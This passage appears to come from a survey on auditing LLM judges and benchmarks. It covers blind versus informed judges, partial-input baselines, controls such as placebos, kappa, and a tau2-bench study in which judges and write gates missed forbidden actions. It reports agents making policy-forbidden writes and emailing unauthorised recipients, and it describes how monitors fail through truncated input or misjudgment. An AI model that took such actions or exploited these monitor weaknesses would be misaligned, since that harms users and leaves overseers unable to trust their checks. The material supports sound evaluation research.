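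The data-processing inequality limits how well a blind judge can do from the claim alone, but results from three judges don't show where that limit is. A judge that knew more of the facts might well score above 0.587.

The measured benefit also depends on how found errors are counted. In a larger sample from RAGTruth, with 562 marked errors, Kumar and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether each complaint pointed at a marked error. By this count, Gemini found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. With the source, it found 173 errors it had missed before and missed 25 it had found, which the totals alone don't show. Under a stricter rule, which gives credit when the judge quotes the marked text, it found 95% without the source and 92% with it. Without the source, the judge quoted so much of each answer that it hit most of the errors, whether or not it had understood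 them. The results from LLM-AggreFact avoid this problem because they don't require matching complaints to marked errors.

Showing the judge the source did not always help much. For summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700. For translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 and 11 percentage points when it had the original sentence. A long document contains the evidence for judging its summary, so the gain was probably small because the judge can't use the document well. An auditor who saw only this result could wrongly conclude that the document was irrelevant.

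### Extra evidence can make a judge worse

Many evaluation pipelines already hold a correct answer for each case, and it seems natural to give it to the judge. Kumar and colleagues tried this with FRANK's news summaries, each of which comes with a reference summary by a person:

| What the judge read besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
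|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| The reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Showing the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, and adding the reference removed 0.160 of that gain, or 82%. Nothing was wrong with the reference, but a correct reference can leave out facts that the article reports. Suppose an article says that a flood injured twelve people and closed a bridge, and the reference mentions only the injuries. A summary that mentions the bridge is faithful to the article, but a judge that relies on the reference flags it as unsupported.

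The judge still had the article and could have found the bridge there. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it compared two short texts instead because that is easier than searching an article. They didn't test this explanation. The result held in three runs, but it comes from one dataset and one judge.

A reference answer works much better when a question has only one correct answer. On HaluEval's questions, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the supporting facts and 0.645 with neither. Part of this advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

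A list of accepted answers can have gaps even for factual questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 26 answers that a dataset marked wrong but their annotators found correct. Scores for these answers averaged 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 from LLM judges given only the list, and 0.65 to 0.78 from judges also given retrieved facts.

Showing a judge the question can also mislead it. On HaluEval, removing the question raised the blind judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790, although Kumar and colleagues had expected it to do worse. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers with the question and 20% without it. Perhaps the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject any other. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause isn't certain.

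Each addition to a judge's input therefore needs its own test, even if the added text is correct.

A judge may also need only a small part of the source. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on 166 answers from RAGTruth, giving it only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source. Its recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 with the whole source.

That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge still had a recall of 0.870 when it saw only the other 89% of the source. The difference was in false complaints, which rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer when the judge saw only the nearest sentences, and nearly tripled when it saw only the rest. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false complaints to 2.88 per correct answer, with almost no loss of recall.

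### When a system acts on the judge's complaints

Some systems send a judge's complaints back to the model that wrote the output, which then revises it. A judge that isn't shown what it needs to check can make the output worse, because the model may change something that was right.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions from IFEval, which set requirements such as a length limit or a keyword. After one round of revision, a program checked the requirements. They ran similar experiments on questions from HaluEval and problems from GSM8K:

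| | IFEval: requirements met | HaluEval: answers correct | GSM8K: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from the blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Complaints from the informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Told what had actually failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the model fixed 90 unmet requirements when given the blind judge's complaints, about as many as the 98 it fixed when told only to revise. But it also broke 331 requirements it had already met, compared with 56 without the complaints. The blind judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331, and the model broke the other 146 while changing something else. When the researchers repeated the process on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell in every round, from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68%.

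The blind judge on IFEval received only the response, without the instruction that contained the requirements. Few people would build a judge that way. A more realistic judge might receive the user's request but not the rules in the system's own configuration. Kumar and colleagues imitated this by deleting the requirements from the request and giving the judge the rest. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points, whereas on the same responses it rose by 6 points when they only told the model to revise.

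On HaluEval, the blind judge was given the question and lacked only the supporting facts, which is also a common setup. The result was about the same as when the model was simply told to revise, so the judge's complaints can't explain the drop. On GSM8K, simply telling the model to revise hurt results far more than the blind judge did. The model had no new information to check its arithmetic against, and it often changed correct solutions.

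With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, blind complaints again lowered the results on all three datasets. Its informed complaints raised all three, whereas Gemini's had slightly lowered the GSM8K result. So the evidence made useful feedback possible, but whether the feedback was useful depended on the judge.

Before the runs, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions, each with a threshold for success. They tested 81, and only 32 met their threshold, although 50 went in the predicted direction. The predictions that blind judges would do worse than informed ones on LLM-AggreFact succeeded. The prediction about the nearest 11% of the source failed because false complaints rose. Most of the numerical predictions derived from the paper's theory also failed, so the measurements are more trustworthy than the theory.

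The record of predictions is in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm when the authors made them. All three work at the company Hosho. They report their failed predictions in detail, but nobody else appears to have repeated the experiments yet.

### Benchmarks that models can pass without the evidence

One way to audit a benchmark is to withhold evidence from the model being tested and keep the grader the same. If the model scores as well without the image, passage or patient data, its score with them isn't evidence that it used them, because a model that ignored them could score the same.

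Researchers in natural language inference made this kind of test popular. A model in this field takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the answer should depend on both sentences, and tests models that are given only the hypothesis.

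Such models can do well because of how people wrote the sentences. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. In the contradiction, she is "not" taking money for them, and the neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, that she sells them to provide for her family. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs can learn such habits and predict many of the labels from the hypothesis alone. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such weaknesses, reports a similar result for reading comprehension, where models trained on only part of the input beat the best published results on several datasets.

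A dataset can still be flawed even if a model fails without the premise. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this by hiding each label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Neither word identifies the label alone, so a model needs both sentences to do better than chance, but it can then read off the label without understanding either one.

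A high score on partial input also does not prove that models with the full input take the same shortcut. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes how to test for this by changing the part of the input that a model may be ignoring and seeing whether its answer changes.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) used a related method on benchmarks for LLM judges. The judge reads the record of an agent's failed run and must name the step that caused the failure. In one set of 311 runs, the benchmark's builders had inserted the errors, and the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the faulty step. Picking the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

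Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved this cue but left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, so they had hardly relied on the cue, although it was available to them. Judges trained on the benchmark's own labels had scored almost 100% but lost 31 to 99 points, so they had depended on it.

### Image benchmarks without the images

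*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from 18 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Five models answered each question eight times from the text alone. They were right 66.7% of the time on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Some questions gave the answer away in their wording, and others asked for general knowledge the models had.

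Yuan and colleagues discarded 40.7% of the 23,250 questions because the models could usually answer them without the image. After two more rounds of filtering, the remaining 7,262 questions still ranked 27 models in nearly the same order as the full set (a correlation of 0.98). A benchmark can therefore rank models fairly well overall even if its scores measure vision poorly.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and they often described the missing image in detail. These percentages include lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD benchmark, one of the six, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical images, and a model that normally scores 80% on such questions would keep 62.5% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

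Asadi and colleagues got a stronger result on ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only model on the benchmark's training questions. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model was trained on questions from the same benchmark, this doesn't mean it has more knowledge of radiology. But it shows that a model can get a top score from the text alone, so a top score can't establish that a model can read an X-ray.

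Comparisons with people also depend on what the people saw. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people the same questions under different viewing conditions. People were 67% accurate after an 80-millisecond glimpse of the image, and 81% accurate if they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had a glimpse, but only 6 beat those who had unlimited time.

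Auditors who run a test without images should keep the prompt unchanged. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower on such a test when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. A benchmark builder who adds such an instruction changes the prompt as well as removing the image, and may miss questions that a model can answer without seeing it.

Asadi and colleagues also propose cleaning a benchmark by dropping every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions on three benchmarks, but lucky guesses account for much of the loss. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right on 49% of the questions. The method also keeps questions that these models happen to guess wrong. On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, a five-option microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%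 with the images, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning. They also say their results don't show that models never use images.

Some benchmarks do require the image for most questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1% and 9% without it.

### Recognising the name or using the evidence

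Benchmarks in the life sciences often give an agent data about a named gene or disease and ask it to predict an outcome that is already on record. The agent may reason from the data or recognise the name and remember what happened. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026), who both work at the company Zo Labs, separated these possibilities by changing the names and the data independently.

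Their main test has 286 cases, each of which pairs a gene with a disease. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5, has to predict whether a drug programme that finished Phase II of its clinical trials went any further. It receives a dossier of mostly numerical data, such as counts of genetic associations. Brilli and Georgila hid the names by replacing them with meaningless codes and left the numbers unchanged:

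| What the agent received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Names and dossier | 78.3% |
| Dossier with the names hidden | 53.1% |
| Names without the dossier | 83.6% |
| Always predicting the more common outcome | 52.1% |

With the names hidden, the agent did little better than someone who always gives the same answer. Simple statistical models trained on the genetic data did no better, so the dossier seems to contain little information about this outcome, and a score of 78% had to come mainly from another source.

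To test whether the agent remembered the outcomes, Brilli and Georgila asked it for the recorded result instead of a prediction and let it answer "unknown". It gave an answer in 238 cases and was right in 83.6% of them. These answers matched its earlier predictions 93.7% of the time. When it also stated how many drug programmes the database listed for a pair, its numbers had a correlation of 0.65 with the true ones. Nobody could work out that number from biology, so the agent had probably learned something about the records. In a repeat of 150 cases with full logs, it made no searches.

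This still does not prove that memory produced the predictions. The agent was not noticeably more accurate on the pairs it said it recognised. Hiding a gene's name also stops the agent from legitimately using what an expert would know about the gene. The researchers tried replacing the name with a description of the gene's function, but a model could identify the gene from 114 of 120 descriptions.

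How much the names matter depends on what else the prompt contains. In one published task, the agent has to pick the gene responsible for a trait, given little more than a name and a list of candidate genes. Hiding the names cut its score from 74.2% to 8.2%, slightly below the 9.3% expected by chance. Because this removes nearly everything that could lead to the answer, the drop doesn't show that the agent cheated. It does show that the task tests what the agent already knows, not how it reasons from evidence in the prompt.

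In LitQA2, a set of questions about research papers, each question comes with the passage that answers it. Brilli and Georgila deleted more and more words from 96 passages but always kept the names:

| Words deleted from the passage | Correct with names | Correct with names hidden | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0 |
| 33% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 1.0 |
| 66% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 9.4 |
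| All | 53.1% | 39.6% | 13.5 |

The names made no difference when the agent could see the whole passage, but they helped it more as it saw less of the passage. A benchmark builder could therefore reduce reliance on recognition by supplying enough evidence to settle each question, even without hiding any names.

### Why deleting the evidence is not enough

An unchanged score after deletion shows that a model can reach the score without the evidence, but it may still use the evidence when it is there. A changed score is ambiguous because deletion also shortens the prompt and may leave it in a form the model handles badly. In the drug-programme test, deleting the dossier raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.6%, and Brilli and Georgila could not determine why.

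A model can also do worse after a deletion that removes no relevant evidence. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compares LLaVA, a model that reads images and text, with Vicuna, the language model inside it. On text questions that need no image, LLaVA did consistently worse than Vicuna, although both received the same text. If LLaVA's score drops when an auditor removes an image, part of the drop may come from this weakness on text alone.

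Auditors have three main ways to narrow down the cause:

| Control | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo: irrelevant text of the same length in place of the evidence | Whether any text in that place has the same effect | The text may distract the model or supply wrong answers |
| Positive control: a line that gives away the answer | Whether the experiment can detect the use of evidence at all | An obvious line is easier to use than scattered evidence |
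| Replacement: evidence that calls for a different answer | Whether the answer follows the evidence | The change may look unnatural |

Kumar and colleagues used a placebo with their judge on RAGTruth. They replaced each source with the source of another answer, from the same task and of the same length:

| What the judge read | Marked errors found | False complaints per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
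| The answer | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| The answer and an unrelated source | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The answer and its own source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

Showing the judge an unrelated source produced about half of the increase in errors found, because the judge made more complaints overall and some of them identified real errors. Comparing only recall with and without the true source would have made the whole increase look like an effect of the evidence. Only the true source reduced false complaints, which distinguishes its effect from that of the unrelated source.

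Placebo text can have strong effects of its own. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) tests models that read several proposed solutions before answering a problem. Solutions to unrelated problems, similar in total length to the relevant solutions, lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points compared with no solutions. Relevant solutions lowered it by almost as much. More than half of the wrong answers in the placebo runs (104 of 192) matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems, so the models were apparently copying from the placebo. The similar drops in accuracy therefore don't show that length was to blame.

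*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates these effects by keeping the length of the text and the position of the evidence fixed. The model has to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". The surrounding text is neutral in one version and lists codes for other things in another. Any difference in the model's performance between the two must therefore come from the content of the surrounding text.

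Brilli and Georgila learned little from giving the agent another case's dossier as a placebo, because the original dossier had hardly any predictive value. They therefore recommend using placebos only where the original evidence is known to be informative.

The positive control was a single added line that agreed with the true outcome 95% of the time. The agent followed it almost always and scored 96.2%. When the line was unrelated to the outcome, the agent still followed it and scored 47.9%. The experiment could therefore detect an agent's use of a plain hint. This doesn't show that the agent could combine a dozen weak signals from a dossier, so a failure to use the dossier remains hard to interpret.

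Replacement is often the most informative control, because it leaves the prompt's form intact and should change the answer in a specific way. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) used it on questions about whether an object appears in a photo. When the researchers removed the photo, the models' accuracy fell to about chance, which suggests that the models rely on the photo. But when the researchers replaced the object in the photo with something unrelated, six models still answered that the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases, seemingly because they inferred it from the rest of the scene. Deleting the photo could not reveal this, because it removed the scene too.

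An auditor can test an LLM judge by replacing the reference answer so that the correct verdict flips. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told judges to grade answers strictly by the reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected answers that matched the new reference, apparently because they contradicted what it had learned in training.

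The judge had both texts and only needed to compare them, so its input was sufficient and the fault was in its judgment. Better judges did help here. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 percentage points on the same questions, while a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters lost 49 and the version of it that reasons before answering lost 14.

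## Compare checks that read different evidence with human labels

An auditor needs cases whose correct verdict is known to plant failures or to run a judge with and without some piece of evidence. Ordinary work doesn't come with correct verdicts, but a team often has more than one way to check it, such as a judge that reads the transcript and a script that reads the database. The auditor can run both on the same cases, see where they disagree, and have people label a sample to find out which is right.

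### The procedure

1. Run every check on the same saved cases, and list what each one reads.
2. Choose a sample that includes cases where the checks disagree and cases where they agree.
3. Have two people label the sample independently, without seeing any check's verdict.
4. Compare each check's verdicts with the labels, and do the same for a rule that always answers "yes".

Labels are expensive, and disagreements between checks are the most informative cases, so it makes sense to label a larger share of disagreements than of agreements. The error estimate must then weight each labelled case by the number of cases it represents. Suppose two checks disagree on 100 of 1,000 cases, and people label 50 of those and 50 of the other 900. If one check is wrong on 30 of the labelled disagreements and 2 of the labelled agreements, its error rate in the sample is 32%. But each labelled disagreement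 represents 2 cases and each labelled agreement represents 18, so the check made an estimated 60 + 36 = 96 errors across all 1,000 cases, a rate of 9.6%. More than a third of those estimated errors are in cases where the checks agree, and a review of the disagreements alone would miss them.

Human labelers need a separate question for each property being tested, because an agent can reach the right result while breaking a rule. They should also see evidence that the checks lack. If they read only the transcript the judge reads, a false success message like the one in MedAgentBench will mislead both them and the judge, and their labels will match the judge's wrong verdict.

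A disagreement doesn't show whether the mistaken check lacked the deciding evidence or misread it, so the auditor still has to look for that evidence in the check's input.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two checks that both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither looks at the case. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two give the same verdict, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept its own pass rate but ignored the case. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

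If 10 of the 40 incomplete runs crash without saving a file, the file gate passes the other 90 of the 100 runs. It is right about 70 runs, the 60 complete ones it passes and the 10 crashed ones it fails. By chance it would be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.29. If every run saves a file, the gate passes all 100, so it is right 60% of the time and kappa is 0.

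Kappa can also be negative. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked an LLM judge to predict from screenshots which of two versions of a web page had won a real A/B test, an experiment that shows each version to different visitors. On the 33 new tests where the judge's repeated votes were unanimous, it was right 75.8% of the time. But version B won 31 of the 33, so always picking B would have been right 93.9% of the time. The judge picked A six times, wrongly each time, and missed both tests that A won, which gave it a kappa of −0.10. Thirty-three tests are too few to show that the judge is worse than chance in general, but its 75.8% accuracy is misleading without the 93.9% baseline.

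If a check is no more accurate than a rule that always answers "yes", its accuracy is no reason to trust it, but it may still be useful. Suppose 5% of deployments are bad, and a check rejects half of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It is right 88% of the time, compared with 95% for always answering "yes", yet a rejection raises the chance that a deployment is bad from 5% to 21%. An auditor should therefore report false passes and false fails separately, along with kappa and the always-"yes" baseline.

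Some label sets need a higher baseline. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that simple predictors reading only the surface form of two answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets. A judge that matches 65% of the labels in such a set may therefore have learned nothing about quality.

Percent agreement and kappa also have to cover the same cases to be comparable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human votes on MT-Bench, where people pick the better of two chatbot answers or call a tie. The judge with the highest kappa matched 84.9% of the votes, but its kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. But if the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be about a third, and correcting for it would lower 84.9% only to 0.77.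 The percentage leaves out the pairs that people called ties, which probably explains much of the rest of the gap.

### Four checks on the same 2,160 conversations

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, followed this procedure on tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Two models, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini, worked through 90 airline and retail tasks three times under each of four settings, which makes 2,160 episodes. An episode is one conversation with a simulated customer. Four checks then scored every episode:

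| Check | What it reads |
|---|---|
| State-based scoring, the benchmark's own | The final database, the expected database and a list of required actions |
| Judge (gpt-4.1-mini) | The customer's situation, the messages, and the tool calls with their results |
| Judge with policy | The same, plus the company's policy document |
| Write rule | Whether the task calls for a write, and whether one occurred |

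In one episode, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent does so even though the policy forbids it. State-based scoring fails the episode because the database changed. The write rule fails it because the agent made a write in a task that called for none. The judge passes it because the conversation it reads is polite and ends well.

The table shows how often pairs of checks gave the same verdict. Im reports the percentages, and the kappa values follow from them, apart from rounding:

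| Pair | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, run twice | 98.2% | 0.82 |
| Judge and write rule | 78.2% | 0.13 |
| State-based scoring and write rule | 76.1% | 0.50 |
| State-based scoring and judge | 56.2% | 0.07 |

The judge is highly repeatable, but its verdicts are almost unrelated to the final state of the database. State-based scoring passed 53.4% of the episodes, so a rule that passes everything would have agreed with it nearly as often as the judge did. When the two disagreed, the judge had almost always passed the episode. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that state-based scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the other 1,153.

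State-based scoring isn't the truth either. Its list of expected states can be wrong, and in the benchmark's phone-company tasks, which Im didn't use, it can't see a forbidden refuel. So two annotators labelled 120 episodes, chosen to cover each kind of disagreement. They saw the policy, the full conversation and the writes with their results, but no check's verdict and no expected answers. For each episode they decided whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to write or to hold back. After weighting, the checks agreed with them as follows:

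| Check | Task handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Write rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| State-based scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |

The judge did about as well as always answering "yes" to whether the agent had handled the task. In 39.9% of all episodes, the judge passed the agent and the annotators failed it, while the reverse happened in 1.8%.

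On policy compliance, no check beat the always-yes rule. The labels may be part of the reason, because the annotators at first agreed on only 65% of the episodes. They met once, decided to judge compliance by the final outcome, and relabeled all 120 episodes on this question. Their agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa slipped from 0.32 to 0.31 because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from 49% to 63%. When one answer dominates, kappa can stay low even as people disagree less, so Im also reports Gwet's AC1, which rose from 0.32 to 0.60. Im draws no conclusion about which check is best on policy compliance.

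### Why the judge passed forbidden writes

In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent made a write in a task that called for none, and the annotators agreed that it should not have. The write rule flagged all 11, but the judge passed them all, with or without the policy.

The write rule scored perfectly on the 11 episodes because each one contains an unexpected write, and the rule by definition fails any episode that does. Someone had also supplied the hard part of the judgment, which is whether each task called for a write. The rule's results on the other labels are more informative. Of the 53 episodes where the annotators found the decision about writing wrong, it caught 24. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a write and one occurred, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule reads only whether a write occurred, and no rule limited to that input could distinguish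 these writes from correct ones.

The judge's failure has a different cause. At first it could have been missing evidence, because Im's software cut each tool result to 600 characters and each conversation to 12,000, and 57 of the 120 labelled conversations were longer than that. Im therefore repeated the test with the full text and added two stronger judges:

| Judge or check | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
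|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write rule | 0 | 2 |
| State-based scoring | 0 | 9 |

With the full conversation and the policy, the small judge had nearly everything the annotators had, and it still passed all 11. This suggests that it had adequate input but used it poorly. Reading the same conversations without the policy, gpt-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, failed 34 of the 53 episodes with a wrong decision about writing, while the small judge failed 6. The conversations must therefore have contained evidence that the small judge didn't use. Here a better judge helped and adding the policy didn't, whereas in the experiments with blind and informed judges, adding the source usually helped more than using a better judge.

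The policy made gpt-5.6 Sol a worse judge. With the policy, the judge caught all 11 forbidden writes and 51 of the 53 wrong decisions, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators found correct in every respect. The gap between its rejection rates for wrong decisions and fully correct episodes fell from 44 percentage points without the policy to 23 with it. A team that tested this judge only on known violations would have missed the false rejections and concluded that the policy made it perfect.

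Without the policy, gpt-5.6 Sol agreed with the annotators on the task 73.7% of the time, slightly less than the write rule. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the interval runs from 14 points worse to 8 points better for the model, so either check could agree with the annotators noticeably more often than the other.

The main judge was a small model from 2025, and all three judges came from OpenAI, so other judges may do better. Im was one of the two annotators, and the other was a colleague at the same company. Hiding the checks' verdicts reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. The main results for task handling and for decisions about writing also held when Im used only the labels that both annotators had agreed on before discussion. There were only eleven forbidden writes. Even if the episodes were independent, passing 11 out of 11 would be compatible with a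 true pass rate as low as 76%, and episodes from the same task aren't independent.

### A gate that had lost the evidence

The study also contains a real case of insufficient input, in the gates meant to prevent forbidden writes. In three of the four settings, a language model reviewed each write before it took effect. In the first, the system only recorded the model's objections. In the second, it also sent them back so the agent could correct the write, and in the third it could block the write.

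Without gates, forbidden writes occurred in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%), nearly all of them in the airline tasks. The gates didn't reduce this rate significantly. In the retail tasks, they seemed to do harm. With gpt-4.1 as the agent, the strictest setting turned 17 episodes from right to wrong by the write rule's standard, and 4 from wrong to right. This difference could be chance, since it was no longer significant after I corrected for running eight such tests.

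Im then read the traces of individual episodes. The reviewing model received only a digest of the conversation's last 20 messages, each cut to its first 800 characters. If the digest was still longer than 6,000 characters, it included only the last 8 messages.

In one episode, a customer asked for a change to an order, which was allowed because the order was still pending. The tool result included that status, but only at character 950. The gate rejected the change five times, mostly because it found no confirmation of the order's status, and then blocked it. In another episode, the customer had proved their identity early in the conversation, but long tool results pushed those messages out of the digest. The gate treated the customer as unauthenticated, and the agent gave up after three rejections.

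The gate's objections were reasonable given what it could read. The same digest could have come from an order that was no longer pending or a customer who had never proved who they were. A stronger model reading the same digest would still have either blocked good requests or allowed bad ones. The remedy is to always include the order's status and the result of the identity check in the digest.

The 800-character limit truncated 59.4% of tool results in the retail tasks and 27.5% in the airline tasks, which fits the pattern of harm. But Im confirmed the fault only in these two episodes, both of which the judge passed. Im also didn't repair the digest and rerun the experiment, so nobody knows how much of the difference the fault explains.

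The same kind of fault nearly affected the human labels. While preparing the material for the annotators, Im found that the software was cutting off tool results there too, and fixed it before labelling began. An auditor should examine what the annotators read as carefully as what the automated checks read.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, used human labels to settle disagreements between two graders. The first, a pipeline of fixed rules and LLM judges, reads the transcript, logs kept by the simulated services that the agent uses, and the files left at the end. The second, a single LLM judge, reads the source code of the pipeline's grader and the whole conversation, including every tool call. It doesn't see the service logs or the final files.

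In more than 2,000 runs by five models, the pipeline found 27 safety violations, such as emailing someone the task never authorised, and 118 robustness problems, meaning trouble recovering from tool errors. The conversation-only judge missed 12 of the violations and 15 of the robustness problems. Two annotators reviewed these 27 disagreements with all the evidence in front of them. They also reviewed 100 cases where the graders agreed, and they didn't know which cases were which:

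| Cases | Number | Pipeline right | Conversation-only judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disagreements | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Robustness disagreements | 15 | 13 | 1 |
| Both graders reported a problem | 50 | 47 | 47 |
| Neither grader reported a problem | 50 | 48 | 48 |

One of the two graders should have been right in each robustness disagreement, but the numbers leave one case unexplained. Overall, the annotators clearly sided with the pipeline. But all 27 disagreements were about problems that only the pipeline had reported, so the review couldn't show whether the judge had found any that the pipeline missed.

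The last row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. In 2 of the 50 cases where neither grader reported a problem, the annotators apparently found one. Ye and colleagues matched these cases to the disagreements instead of drawing them at random, so the rate may not apply to other runs. If it did, 2,000 runs would contain about 80 problems that both graders missed, three times the number of disagreements.

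When Ye and colleagues gave the judge the complete service logs, it still missed the same 12 safety violations. It also missed one more robustness problem and raised 2 false alarms on 50 clean cases. The judge had the tool calls and the rules from the start but failed to apply the rules, whereas a program that matches each call against a list of forbidden actions applies them every time. The pipeline's advantage on safety therefore came from how it checked the evidence rather than from its access to the logs. The problem was similar on nine other models, and across all 14 models the conversation-only judge missed 37 of 96 safety violations.

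On 100 randomly chosen grading criteria from the same benchmark's general tasks, Gemini 3 Flash gave the same score as people 96% of the time, but as the conversation-only judge it missed 44% of the safety violations. The sampled criteria were open-ended ones, such as the quality of a text. Ye and colleagues don't report kappa or how often the most common score occurred, so it's unclear how hard 96% was to reach.

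Ye and colleagues also had two people audit the grading criteria for 180 tasks. The auditors read each task's instructions, criteria and available evidence. They found that the criteria matched the intended skill in 94.4% of the tasks, covered the main conditions for success in 96.1%, and relied on evidence the grader could see in 97.2%. Of the five tasks that failed this last check, three were among the 50 involving images or video.

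This third question is an easy way to look for insufficient input, and any team can ask it about its own criteria before running anything. A "yes" means only that the auditors thought relevant evidence was available. To show that the evidence is enough, someone still has to look for a good case and a bad case that would leave the same evidence.

### Repeated and shared verdicts

Teams often test a judge by running it twice, because this needs no labels. Chen and colleagues point out that a judge that gives every case the same verdict is perfectly stable and detects nothing. They measured both stability and detection in seven judges using edited scientific claims, with people deciding which edits mattered. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only the wording, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit made the claim go beyond the evidence.

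A stable judge can also have a strong bias. Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself. It also picked the answer in the same position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Norman and colleagues recommend swapping the order of the answers and measuring repeatability, position bias and kappa together.

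Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same 1,000 items, each asking how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The judges tended to be wrong on the same items, with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

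9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time.

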